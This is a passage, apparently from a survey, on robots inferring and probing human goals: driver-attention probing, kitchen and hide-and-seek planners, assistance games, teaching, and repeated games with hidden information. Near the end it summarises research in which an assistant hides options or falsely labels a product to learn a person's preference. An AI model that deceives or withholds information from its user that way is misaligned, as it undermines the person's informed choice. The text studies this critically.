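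G(a_R) = H(b) − E[ H(b′) ].

Here b′ is the robot's belief after the person has responded to a_R, and the average is over all responses the robot considers possible. This quantity is the mutual information between the person's goal and the response. It is never negative, although a single surprising response can make the robot less certain about the goal.

The planner then chooses the action with the highest expected value of

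task payoff + w · G(a_R),

where the weight w sets how much task payoff the robot will give up for one bit. At the crossing, creeping forward reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 whichever way the driver reacts, a gain of 0.53 bits. Since that creep is worth 0.8 points, a weight of about 1.5 points per bit would reproduce the right decision.

The same weight gives wrong answers in other situations. Suppose the driver has slowed once and the robot could creep forward again, with the driver reacting independently each time. The next table compares the information gained from each creep with its value to a robot that works out all the consequences.

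| Situation | Information gain (bits) | Worth before costs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First creep | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Second creep, after the driver has slowed once | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| First creep, if a crash scores −100 instead of −10 | 0.53 | 0 |

The second creep provides less than half as much information as the first but is nearly as valuable, because it identifies some of the distracted drivers who happened to slow the first time. In the last row, one creep cannot raise the robot's confidence enough for it to go, so it will yield whatever it observes, but a planner with a fixed weight would still creep forward.

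In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) criticise weighted terms because the result can be sensitive to the weight and the controller may go on reducing uncertainty when this no longer helps the task. Their controller treats exploration as a separate decision. It generates several informative manoeuvres, each with a fallback, and discards any that it cannot verify as safe or that would reduce performance by more than a set limit. It carries out the most informative one left, or keeps to its existing plan if none remains.

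They demonstrated the controller on a quadrotor with unknown air drag and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. Unlike air or tarmac, a person may react to being tested. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) applies an implicit form of dual control to people, with no separate term for information. Such a planner, like the robot that found the 0.8, probes only when it predicts that probing will help the task.

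### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* points out that a car that treats other cars as moving obstacles is physically safe but defensive, because it ignores how they react to it. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) made a robot car use those reactions to find out whether a driver was attentive or distracted. Its objective was the fall in entropy of its belief about the driver's state, plus a task reward multiplied by a weight. The task reward kept the car from crashing while it tested the driver's reactions.

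The planner considers a short sequence of moves for the car. For each kind of driver, it computes the driver's best reply to the whole sequence and the car's updated belief after that reply. It then averages the entropy of these updated beliefs, weighting each kind of driver by its current probability. It improves the sequence by calculating how a small change in the car's moves would alter each driver's reply. The car makes the first move, observes the real response, updates its belief and plans again. The update uses the noisily rational model, so an unexpected response does not rule out either kind of driver.

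Sadigh and colleagues use two sets of payoffs to represent the two kinds of driver. They learned a general set from people's driving in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent distraction. Their planner assumes that the driver knows the car's sequence of actions in advance, which makes the driver the "pure follower" that Fisac and colleagues object to.

The car had no instructions for how to probe, but it found a recognisable test in each of three scenarios. It edged into the other driver's lane on a highway, braked slightly when a car was behind it, and inched into an intersection. An attentive driver would slow down or keep a greater distance, while a distracted one would carry on. A passive car, which only avoided collisions and updated its belief about the driver from what it happened to see, stayed in its lane or waited at the intersection. In simulation,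 the passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each of them encountered both the probing and the passive car, sometimes while watching the road and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The cars gave "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These figures appear to pool the two cars, so they do not measure the effect of probing. Compared directly with the passive car, the probing car did better in both conditions, giving "attentive" a higher probability when the driver was attentive and a lower one when the driver was distracted.

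All the differences were statistically significant, but the analysis used repeated readings from only eight people, so the tiny p-values are weak evidence about drivers in general. The probing car also became more careful as it learned. When the drivers were distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less, and stopped or backed up at the intersection.

Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's state stays the same. They acknowledge that a defensive driver might become aggressive when a robot tests her, in which case the probe would change the state it was meant to measure. They also did not test whether people accept such probes. The participants had no particular reason to help the car estimate their state or to mislead it, so the study cannot show how probing works with a partner or an opponent.

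### Scoring the states where goals diverge

Ghose and colleagues tried probing with both. Expected information gain changes whenever the robot's belief changes, so they looked instead for states that are informative whatever the robot believes. In these states, called critical decision points, the person's next action would depend on their goal.

To predict the person's next action a under goal g, the robot averages the n plausible policies in its bank for that goal:

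π̄_g(a | s, h) = (1/n) · Σ_i π_g,i(a | s, h),

where s is the state and h is the history of the interaction. The robot then compares these predictions for every pair of goals and adds up the differences:

M(s, h) = Σ_{g<g′} D( π̄_g(· | s, h), π̄_g′(· | s, h) ).

D can be any symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two goals give identical predictions and 1 if the predictions do not overlap. The state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

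Suppose a hider may be following route A, B or C. At one junction, A and B turn left and C turns right. The pairs AB, AC and BC differ by 0, 1 and 1, which add up to an M of 2. At another junction, A turns left, B turns right, and C is equally likely to go either way. The pairs now differ by 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so M is again 2. A seeker that has already ruled out C learns nothing at the first junction but learns the route at the second. M is the same at both because it doesn't account for what the seeker already believes about the route.

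Ghose and colleagues see an advantage in a score that does not depend on the robot's belief or the history. In their view, a measure that follows the robot's current uncertainty can make it over-explore states that are unlikely to reveal the true goal. The robot also needs to calculate a fixed score only once for each state, so it can map the critical decision points before the encounter begins.

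At each turn, the robot goes through four steps.

1. It builds a tree of possible futures in which the robot and the person move alternately. The tree branches over the robot's possible actions, and it takes each response by the person from the policies for the goal that currently seems most likely.
2. It scores the end of every branch for progress on the task and for how informative the person's next move would be.
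3. It carries out the first robot action on the best branch and discards the rest of the plan.
4. It observes the person's action a_H and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using π̄_g(a_H | s, h) as the probability of that action under goal g.

In the second step, the published formula combines a task cost C with the disagreement score M as J = λ₁·C + λ₂·M, and the robot selects the branch with the lowest J. With positive weights, this would steer the robot away from critical decision points, because M is highest where the goals disagree most. The surrounding explanation makes clear that a high M should count in a branch's favour, so the objective to minimise is λ₁·C − λ₂·M.

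The kitchen version is harder to interpret. It replaces the task cost with a generality score, which estimates how often the policies in the bank would produce the planned sequence of actions. High generality is desirable, so this term also needs a minus sign. The kitchen version also replaces M with a comparison between the belief based on the person's past actions and the belief based on the planned future actions. Ghose and colleagues call this term a measure of *dis*similarity but say they calculate it with cosine similarity, which is high when the two beliefs are alike. If the program uses the cosine itself, minimising it already favours a change of belief, and the printed sign is right for that term. Either way, the term depends on the robot's belief, so the kitchen planner is closer to expected information gain than the general definition suggests.

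### Thirty recipes

The test kitchen's 30 recipes fall into six families: oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie and stew. The person always moves first. A recipe takes 18.7 steps on average if nobody makes a wrong move, and about twice as many if none of the robot's actions help.

Considering every possible action would take too long, so the robot plans four moves ahead and considers only the five most common continuations at each point, which still gives up to 625 futures. The robot gives generality a weight of 1 and the change in belief a weight of 10.

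Many recipes begin with the same steps, so the robot can help while probing for the person's goal. In one of Ghose and colleagues' examples, the robot suspects that the dish is either oatmeal or parfait. It fetches a spoon, which is useful for both, and leaves the person to choose between salt for oatmeal and sugar for parfait. When the person fetches sugar, the robot fetches a glass for the parfait. Each shared step the robot completes also leaves fewer for the person, who must eventually do something that only some of the recipes require.

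Ghose and colleagues compared their planner with three others in simulation, running each planner on all the recipes in three trials.

| Planner | How it chooses an action | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Prefers actions that suit many dishes and are expected to change its belief | 0.70 |
| Information gain maximisation, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | Seeks the largest gain in information, with a reward for actions that fit the likeliest dish | 7.02 |
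| Critical decision points without history | Scores each state without considering earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | Infers the likeliest dish and helps with it, without probing | 11.0 |

The full method usually first named the right dish within the first third of the meal. A first correct guess can be luck, so the researchers also recorded the last wrong guess. For the full method, this came around the midpoint, earlier than for any other planner.

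The large difference between 0.70 and 7.02 extra steps does not show that critical decision points find revealing moments better than information gain does, because the two planners also have different task terms. The information-gain planner receives a reward for helping with the most likely dish, so it fetches the wrong things if its early guess is wrong. The full method receives a reward for actions that would be useful even if its guess were wrong, and this alone could save many steps.

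Ghose and colleagues tested each of their two terms separately. With generality alone, the robot predicted the dish well but wasted steps, because it kept to general actions when the dish needed something specific. With the belief term alone, it wasted fewer steps but predicted the dish poorly. The combination was better than either on every measure. The belief term's poor predictions are surprising because it was meant to seek information, so the uncertainty about its sign matters for more than notation. One explanation is that, in the kitchen, the robot learns much of what it needs about the person's goal by taking general actions, which leave the specific choices to the person.

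The rules of the kitchen may also favour this tactic. Neither side can wait or repeat an action, so the robot must act even when it has nothing specific to do, and a person who runs out of shared steps has to take one that reveals their goal. If the robot could wait, it might learn just as much by watching for one turn, and if the person could wait for the robot to commit itself, perhaps neither would learn anything.

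The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed goals. Ghose and colleagues trained the goal predictor on sequences generated by the same recipe models that controlled the cooks, so the only errors in the robot's model of the person were the predictor's own.

The tests with a real robot arm consisted of two meals, with one of the researchers as the cook. The table gives the extra steps for each planner.

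| Meal | Full method | Information gain | Without history | Bayesian Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kale and tomato smoothie | 1 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Nut and chocolate parfait | 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

In the second meal, the robot using the full method mistook the parfait for a version with fruit and fetched unneeded strawberries and blueberries. The researcher described each action aloud and a program matched the words to a list, so the robot did not have to recognise the actions by sight. These trials show that the planner can run on a physical robot, but two meals are too few to show how well it works with people who do not know how it chooses.

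### Driving a hider towards a junction

A seeker cannot offer a hider useful help, so it must influence the hider in another way. In Ghose and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, both robots have forward-facing cameras. When the hider sees the seeker, it makes a fixed evasive manoeuvre, then returns to its private route once it is out of the seeker's sight. While the hider is dodging, its movements reveal more about where the seeker is than about where the hider was going.

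The seeker divides the map into a grid. For each cell, it predicts what a hider on each route would do if the hider could not see the seeker. It marks cells with a disagreement score of at least 4 as critical decision points. The seeker sees the hider only some of the time, so unlike the kitchen robot, it does not use the history of the game.

For each possible future, the seeker calculates

J = ( λ₁·C_task + λ₂·C_CDP ) / b(g),

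where C_task includes the distance between the seeker and the hider, and C_CDP is the distance from the hider's predicted position to the nearest critical decision point. Both distances should be small, so minimising J is correct as printed. Dividing by b(g), the probability of the hider's supposed route, makes a future more costly if it depends on an unlikely route.

The seeker plans five steps ahead whenever it can see the hider, and this produces a two-stage tactic. First, the seeker deliberately comes into view, which makes the hider evade it and move towards a critical decision point. The seeker then moves out of the hider's view and watches in secret. The hider, believing it is unobserved, returns to its route, and its next turn shows the seeker which route that is. If the seeker briefly loses sight of the hider, it continues with its stored plan in the hope of meeting the hider again.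 When the plan runs out, it goes back to exploring.

Ghose and colleagues compared the seeker with two others on four simulated maps: three single rooms and a crossroads with four hallways. Each map had six to eight possible routes, and each experiment consisted of 20 games of up to 100 steps. One of the other seekers explored at random and updated its belief whenever it saw the hider. The second planned ahead like the main method, but only to reduce its distance from the hider. The seeker that used critical decision points was the fastest on every map.

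In a laboratory, one of the researchers controlled the hider with a game controller, seeing only a map and the view from the hider's camera. The seeker played five games against each of six routes and caught the hider in 27 steps on average, compared with about 66 for the random explorer and 51 for the pursuer.

The researchers measured the time to capture because the seeker saw the hider too rarely for a step-by-step record of its guesses to be useful. But a seeker can catch a hider quickly without knowing its route. The successful seeker stayed out of sight near critical decision points, while the pursuer kept appearing and causing the hider to evade it, so some of the improvement may come from stealth alone. A third rival that pursued the hider from out of sight, without steering it anywhere, would have shown how much.

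### The same planner beside a partner and an opponent

Both robots try to create a situation in which the person's next action depends on their goal, but they use opposite tactics. The kitchen robot does work that suits many dishes and leaves the person to make the choice that reveals the goal. The person can see everything the robot does and loses almost nothing by letting it continue. The seeker interrupts the hider and then conceals itself, because the hider's choice reveals the goal only if the hider is no longer reacting to the seeker.

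Ghose and colleagues' method shares only its planning rule across the two games, and they did not solve either game for an equilibrium. The policy banks determine how the person behaves, and the person does not change policy in response to the robot's probing. This matters less in the kitchen, where an efficient cook who ignores the probing still gets help, than in hide-and-seek, where it removes the hider's best defence. The simulated hider dodges the same way every time, without reasoning about why the seeker appeared and then withdrew. A hider who understood the tactic could wait before returning to the route or take a wrong turn at the junction. Either would delay the hider, and the experiments do not show whether the seeker would still gain anything from its detour.

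The two experiments differ in much more than the relationship. The kitchen robot sees the whole state and uses the full history of a long task, while the seeker sees only part of a small map and uses only the present state. Removing the history in the kitchen experiment raised the number of extra steps from 0.70 to 9.46. The robots also measure informativeness differently, since one compares beliefs and the other measures the distance to a marked cell.

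The experiments show that one planning scheme can produce useful probes in two very different settings. Because the settings also differ in sensors, rules and task length, the experiments cannot show which differences in tactics come from having a partner rather than an opponent. Researchers could isolate that effect by keeping the kitchen, recipes and turn-taking the same and changing only the payoffs, for example by paying some of the cooks to finish the dish before the robot can identify it.

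## When the person wants to be understood

The cooks in the kitchen experiment followed their recipes whether or not the robot understood them, but a person who wants help has a reason to make their goal clear.

### A goal that only one partner knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this situation as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later work usually calls an assistance game. It is a Markov game with identical payoffs, in which the person's type is a parameter θ that determines the payoff function. The robot knows only the prior over θ, but both players see every state and every action. The shared payoff doesn't directly reward teaching or learning, but both are worthwhile because a robot that understands θ earns more for both players.

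Alan Fern and colleagues had studied a similar model, the hidden-goal MDP, in which the person is part of the robot's surroundings. In CIRL the person is a player, so the model can represent the person's incentive to teach.

As in the kitchen, only one player has private information, so neither has to reason about the other's beliefs, but they still have to find their policies together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this to a single-agent problem by imagining a coordinator who sees the states and actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The person then takes the action the rule assigns to their own θ. Since the coordinator knows the rule, it can use that action to update its belief about θ before giving the next instructions. Only the coordinator makes decisions, so the game becomes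 a POMDP whose hidden state is just the pair (s, θ).

With 10 possible actions and 30 recipes, the coordinator still has 10³⁰ rules to choose from for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removes this exponential factor. It can do this because the person has full information, so once the robot's plan is fixed, the planner can find the person's best action for each recipe separately, which takes 300 comparisons. The same change lets the planner model the person as less than perfectly rational.

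A real kitchen has no coordinator. The reduction gives the best result the two could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent players would reach that agreement.

### Paperclips and staples

The main example shows why the person should not simply do the best work they can. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

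The robot will learn nothing more about θ, and its payoff is linear in θ, so it should act as if θ equaled the average under its belief. It makes 90 staples if that average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

A person who considers only their own turn makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. Suppose the robot expects this, and θ is 0.49.

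| Person makes | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 45.08 |

Making two staples is worth 0.02 more in itself, but it leads the robot to infer that the person strongly prefers staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, which are worth 4.1 less than 50 of each item would have been.

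The person should make one of each whenever that leads to a higher total. With two staples the total is 92(1 − θ), and with one of each it is 51, so the lower limit for making one of each is θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. In the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each throughout this range, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at θ = 0.5.

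The total, averaged over all values of θ, is 69 with the expert and 69.27 with the teacher. If the robot could observe θ directly, the total would rise only to 69.28. Teaching achieves nearly all of the possible gain because the robot has only three options and the person has three signals.

The person can also teach this robot without any prior agreement. If the person makes one of each item, a robot that assumes the person is an expert infers that θ = 0.5, while a robot that expects teaching infers that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. Both robots then make 50 of each.

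In other games the robot's interpretation matters more. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build one of two Tetris shapes, and the person can often place the next block at the side or on top. The robot can identify the shape from a block on top only if the person would have put the block at the side for the other shape.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random square and chose its own moves. An expert demonstration went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A different rule produced the instructive demonstration by balancing a path's value against how closely it matched what the robot would need to see to infer the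 right payoffs. In the paper's illustration, the instructive demonstration visited both valuable areas.

Over 500 randomly drawn payoff functions, the robot lost less after instructive demonstrations, whether the payoffs depended on three features of the map or on ten. It did best when it assumed the person's choices were moderately noisy. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't tell apart the many payoff functions that predicted the same path. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment shows that instructive demonstrations help the robot, but not whether people teach this way.

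### Questions, and jobs that suit several goals

When the robot and the person share payoffs, the robot can trust the person's signals, unless the two have settled into an inferior equilibrium such as the inverted code in the two-door game. The robot can therefore rely on the answer to a question, and only has to decide whether the answer is worth interrupting the person.

Suppose a kitchen robot must fetch either salt for stew or sugar for parfait. It gains 3 points for the right jar and loses 2 for the wrong one. If it gives stew a probability of 0.8, fetching salt has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 points. If it first asked the person which dish they were making, it would be sure of 3 points, minus a penalty for interrupting, so it should ask if that penalty is less than 1 point. The answer is worth 2.5 points when the probability of stew is 0.5, and 0.25 points when it is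 0.95.

The calculation changes if both dishes also need a spoon, worth 1 point, and the person's next action will show which dish it is. As in the test kitchen, the robot can fetch the spoon, watch, and then fetch the right jar, for a total of 4 points. Knowing the dish from the start would not raise that total, so asking has no value. A robot should first do any useful work that the possible goals share, and ask only when those goals require different actions and it cannot wait.

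*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to assistants that converse in natural language. It fixes a model of the user and lets either side end the conversation. Earlier work on clarification generally assumed that the assistant's first substantive action ended the conversation, which makes a wrong guess irreversible and so exaggerates the value of asking. In the paper's tests, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user, as it would from a real person.

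Waiting can also make a helper less useful. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper in a grid world where a person wants to bring together two blocks of certain colours. A helper that identifies the goal late has little left to do, but one that commits early to the wrong blocks can lose a great deal before it revises its guess. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) criticises an earlier assistant for committing to a single hypothesis, and argues for maintaining and refining several forms of help.

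*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) examines an extreme case, in which the robot can learn nothing about the payoff function until a later time, when it learns the whole function. The best policy balances expected payoff against the ability to serve a range of possible goals afterwards. A kitchen robot in that position might wash the pans, but it should not use the last eggs on a guess about what the person wants.

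### When the robot has to teach

Sometimes the robot knows the payoffs of a shared task and the person has to discover them. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) studied this case in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot and a person cleared a table together over three rounds, and both scored one point for each object that ended up in a bin.

People did not know that the robot could not see a green bin and might push it into a blue bin, knocking the blue one off the table. They also did not know that the robot was too weak to lift the farther of two bottles when that bottle was full of water. The payoff table shows the score for each combination of actions.

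| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fetches the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fetches both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person clears the cups. After seeing the result of a robot action, the person learns the best response to that action with probability α, which the researchers set at 0.9. The robot must therefore decide whether to accept a failure now so that the person may learn from it. The next table gives the expected total if the robot repeats the same action in every round.

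| Robot's action | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 4 | 6 |
| Fetches the near bottle | 3.8 | 6.78 |
| Fetches both bottles | 3.6 | 7.56 |

With two rounds, the robot should do nothing. With three, it should try for both bottles at once and fail, because the person will probably have emptied the bottle by the second round.

Nikolaidis and colleagues proved that when the robot can tell whether the person has learned, it should settle on the best action the person already understands and stop teaching, because a further lesson worth giving with few rounds left would have been worth more earlier. This result makes the best plan quick to compute. But when the robot has to infer what the person has learned, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robot actions.

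They then ran the task with 60 participants and a real robot arm. One version of the robot assumed that people learn only about the action they have just seen. The other assumed that people learn everything from a single lesson, so it started with the near bottle, which carried a smaller penalty, and tried for both bottles in the second round. Six out of ten people had not worked out that the far bottle was too heavy, and left it full.

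The robot whose model assumed less learning scored 42 per cent more when it had to infer what people had learned, and 52 per cent more when the experimenter asked people and gave the robot their answers. Its model also overestimated how quickly people learned, since only 73 per cent had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, although everyone had by the third.

Both robots taught, so the experiment measures the benefit of knowing what a lesson conveys, not the benefit of teaching. It also had no robot that warned people about the heavy bottle in words, though such a warning would have saved the first round.

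### Partners who keep information back

The better-informed partner should not teach at all if teaching takes up enough of the task. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) call a robot opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about it whatever its type. They studied a "capable" robot and a "confused" one, which looked identical and shared the person's payoff, and found that the best policy is sometimes for both robots to behave the same way.

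In one of their experiments, a person and a robot arm built a tower, each adding three blocks. They gained 0.5 points each time they picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they picked different ones, and every tall block added 0.1. The capable robot could lift any block, while the confused robot could lift only small ones. The person placed each block before the robot moved, so the person could not copy the robot's choice.

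In a simplified version that ignores the blocks' colours, transparency lowers the score in short games. If both types of robot always choose small blocks, the person can match them every time, and the tower scores 1.5. If the capable robot chooses tall ones, the person has to guess in the first round. The better guess is "tall", which scores 2.1 with the capable robot and 0.6 with the confused one, or 1.35 on average. Over n rounds, the transparent pair averages 0.6n − 0.45 and the opaque pair 0.5n, so transparency gives the higher score in games of five or more rounds.

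In simulations by Sagheb and colleagues, opacity was also optimal from more starting positions when the interaction was short or when the person learned slowly or forgot.

Two experiments compared the opaque policy with a transparent one, which received a bonus for revealing the robot's type. In an online study, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time and scored higher overall with the opaque partner. The difference was significant for overtaking and turning but not for parking. Thirteen other participants built towers with the real arm. They identified its type 75 per cent of the time when it was transparent and 48 per cent when it was opaque, which is no better than guessing. They still scored higher with the opaque robot. Neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot.

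The researchers chose short tasks in which their theory predicted that an opaque robot would do better, and the bonus pushed the transparent robot away from the best score. The results show that communicating through actions can do more harm than good. They are not a reason to hide information that can be shared without hurting performance, and a "small blocks only" label would have helped every pair.

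*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which a helpful assistant would remove information even when leaving it in place would not lower the payoff. In this version of the game, the person and the assistant may each see things that the other does not. An action interferes with observation if it gives the person a noisier signal, in Blackwell's sense, than another action with the same effects on the state and the payoff.

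An assistant may interfere because it knows something it cannot say. Suppose a person wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, and sees a list of available versions. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. If it has no other way to communicate, its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list. A person who knows this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, even though each deletion looks like a loss of information.

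Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference when the assistant's policy is judged as a whole. This extends to assistance games the rule that free information cannot hurt a well-coordinated team. Individual deletions also become unnecessary if the assistant can talk to the person freely or has no private information. In another example, an assistant with no private information tries an installation that succeeds half the time. The person then chooses whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the software is there and loses 2 if not. The assistant switches logging on because the person gains 0.5 on average with a log and should not run the experiment without one.

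An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. When someone chooses between two computers with ordinary processors, the assistant can't learn whether they would prefer one with graphics chips. It could falsely display one of the two as a graphics machine, see which the person chooses, and use what it learns in later decisions. This incentive disappears if the person can state their preference directly.

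Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. This defence is stronger for the short list of versions than for the false label, which works because the person believes it.

The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, the worse one is worth 0, and the assistant can show either a full manual or a summary that only names the better setting. With the summary, a noisily rational person with β = 1 knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average, picks it 98 per cent of the time and gets an average of 3.93. With the manual, the person is almost always right when the better setting is worth 7 but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, and the average falls to 3.86. Emmons and colleagues attribute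 the result to the difficulty of reading a long document, but the model doesn't include the effort of reading. The summary does better because it makes the person equally likely to choose correctly in both cases, and a different model of human error might reverse the result.

They also simulated a person choosing among five products, where the person and the assistant each knew part of a product's value. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the payoff. The more the assistant knew, the more products it should hide, and if the person chose almost at random, it should hide all but one.

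### From thirty recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

These examples have a handful of goals, and even the test kitchen had only 30. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, with help from an assistant that cannot see the plan. Both earn 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

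The first attempt used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that learns from rewards without planning ahead. Most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even an improved version built only about 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict the block type at each location and the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses those predictions to compare possible moves. Working with a simulated person on houses that were not used in training, the assistant built 27 per cent of the structure and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

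The result depends on how the person is simulated. When Laidlaw and colleagues modelled people as maximising their payoff, the models predicted real players' actions badly and built much faster than the players did. Models that only imitated 18 recorded sessions by five people predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning, and they used one of these to train their final assistant.

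In simulation, AssistanceZero saved the person about 66 of 245 actions. An imitator, trained to predict human actions and then copy an expert helper, much as developers train chatbots before adding feedback from users, saved about 4. Participants then built the same house once for practice and four more times in random order: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If a participant removed one block from a wall that AssistanceZero had built too high, AssistanceZero would remove the rest of the excess.

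The assistant learned a best response to a fixed model of a person. It can use any teaching in the recorded behaviour, but the method does not determine how both sides should teach and learn together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses that problem with algorithms that let a person and an assistant each learn a near-optimal policy through repeated interaction, without a coordinator. The guarantee is theoretical and applies when both players follow the algorithms.

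### People who teach badly or change their minds

Few people would work out that they should start making one of each at θ = 41/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the human half of an optimal pair can't be programmed, but suggest that the solution could help train people as teachers. It is more practical to fit the robot to people as they are, by allowing for noise or by learning from recordings as Laidlaw and colleagues did. The Minecraft study is good evidence that this can work without ideal teachers, but weaker evidence about other tasks, because its model of people came from five players and every correct block had the same value.

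Changing goals are a deeper problem because CIRL treats θ as constant. A person may also still be learning what they like, so an early choice may be an experiment rather than a preference. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who learned by trial and error which of several options gave the highest reward. A robot that modelled this learning improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner, but one that treated them as noisy experts could leave them worse off than if they had no help.

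A designer can account for changing goals by adding a small probability of a switch at each step to the robot's model. Suppose a robot is 99 per cent sure that a person is making stew when the person fetches sugar, an action with a probability of 0.2 if the dish is stew and 0.8 if it is parfait. If the robot assumes that goals never change, its belief in stew falls only to 0.96. If it allows a 5 per cent chance that the person has just switched dishes, the belief falls to 0.80. The robot will then notice a real change much sooner, but the person's mistakes will also mislead it more often.

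The payoff function must then specify which version of the goal counts. If only the latest version counts, the robot could gain by steering the person towards a dish that is easier to make. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids inferring goals by using a robot that tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens later. This protects the person from a wrong guess about what they want, but in the office-supply game, it would give the robot no direct reason to make staples for someone who had just made two.

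## When the person hides the goal

A person who gains when the robot guesses wrong has a reason to mislead it. The two-door game showed that hiding a goal may harm the person more than it helps. Repeated encounters add another drawback, because each time the person uses the secret, they help to reveal it. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this problem in the 1960s.

### A secret that wears out with use

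One of Aumann and Maschler's examples can be read as a person and a robot playing the same small game many times. Chance first picks one of two equally likely states, which stays fixed, and only the person learns which it is. In each play, the person picks top or bottom while the robot picks left or right, and the robot loses whatever the person gains. Both see each other's moves, but the robot does not see the payoffs during play.

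| | Robot picks left | Robot picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Person picks top** | 1 in state 1, 0 in state 2 | 0 |
| **Person picks bottom** | 0 | 0 in state 1, 1 in state 2 |

If they play only once, the person should pick top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. The person's expected payoff is then 1/2, whatever the robot does.

Under this policy, the robot learns the state from the person's first move and then always picks the side that gives the person nothing, so over many plays the person's average payoff falls towards 0. A person who ignores the state and chooses each move by tossing a coin gets 1/4 on average. Aumann and Maschler proved that no policy can do better in the long run.

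The robot learns nothing from the coin tosses, but watching still halves its loss. If it could not see the person's moves, the person could use the secret every time and gain 1/2 per play forever. Because the robot can see the moves, the person conceals the secret and gains only 1/4 per play.

In a short game, the person can save the secret for the end. With two or three plays, the best policy is to toss a coin until the last play and then use the secret. This earns an average of 3/8 per play in a two-play game and 1/3 in a three-play game.

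Revealing a little information early in a long game does not help the person. Suppose that on the first play the person picks top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. After either move, the robot's belief in one of the states rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the person ignores the state from then on, the game is worth 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 per play, less than the 1/4 it was worth at even odds.

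Sometimes the person does better by revealing the secret. If the two payoffs of 1 become −1, a person who ignores the secret loses 1/4 per play, but one who picks bottom in state 1 and top in state 2 loses nothing. The robot learns the state immediately but can't gain from knowing it. Aumann and Maschler's general theorem covers both cases. The person's moves can produce any distribution of robot beliefs that averages to the prior. The long-run value of the game is the highest average payoff the person can get by choosing such a distribution and then ignoring the secret.

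### An attacker with a hidden target

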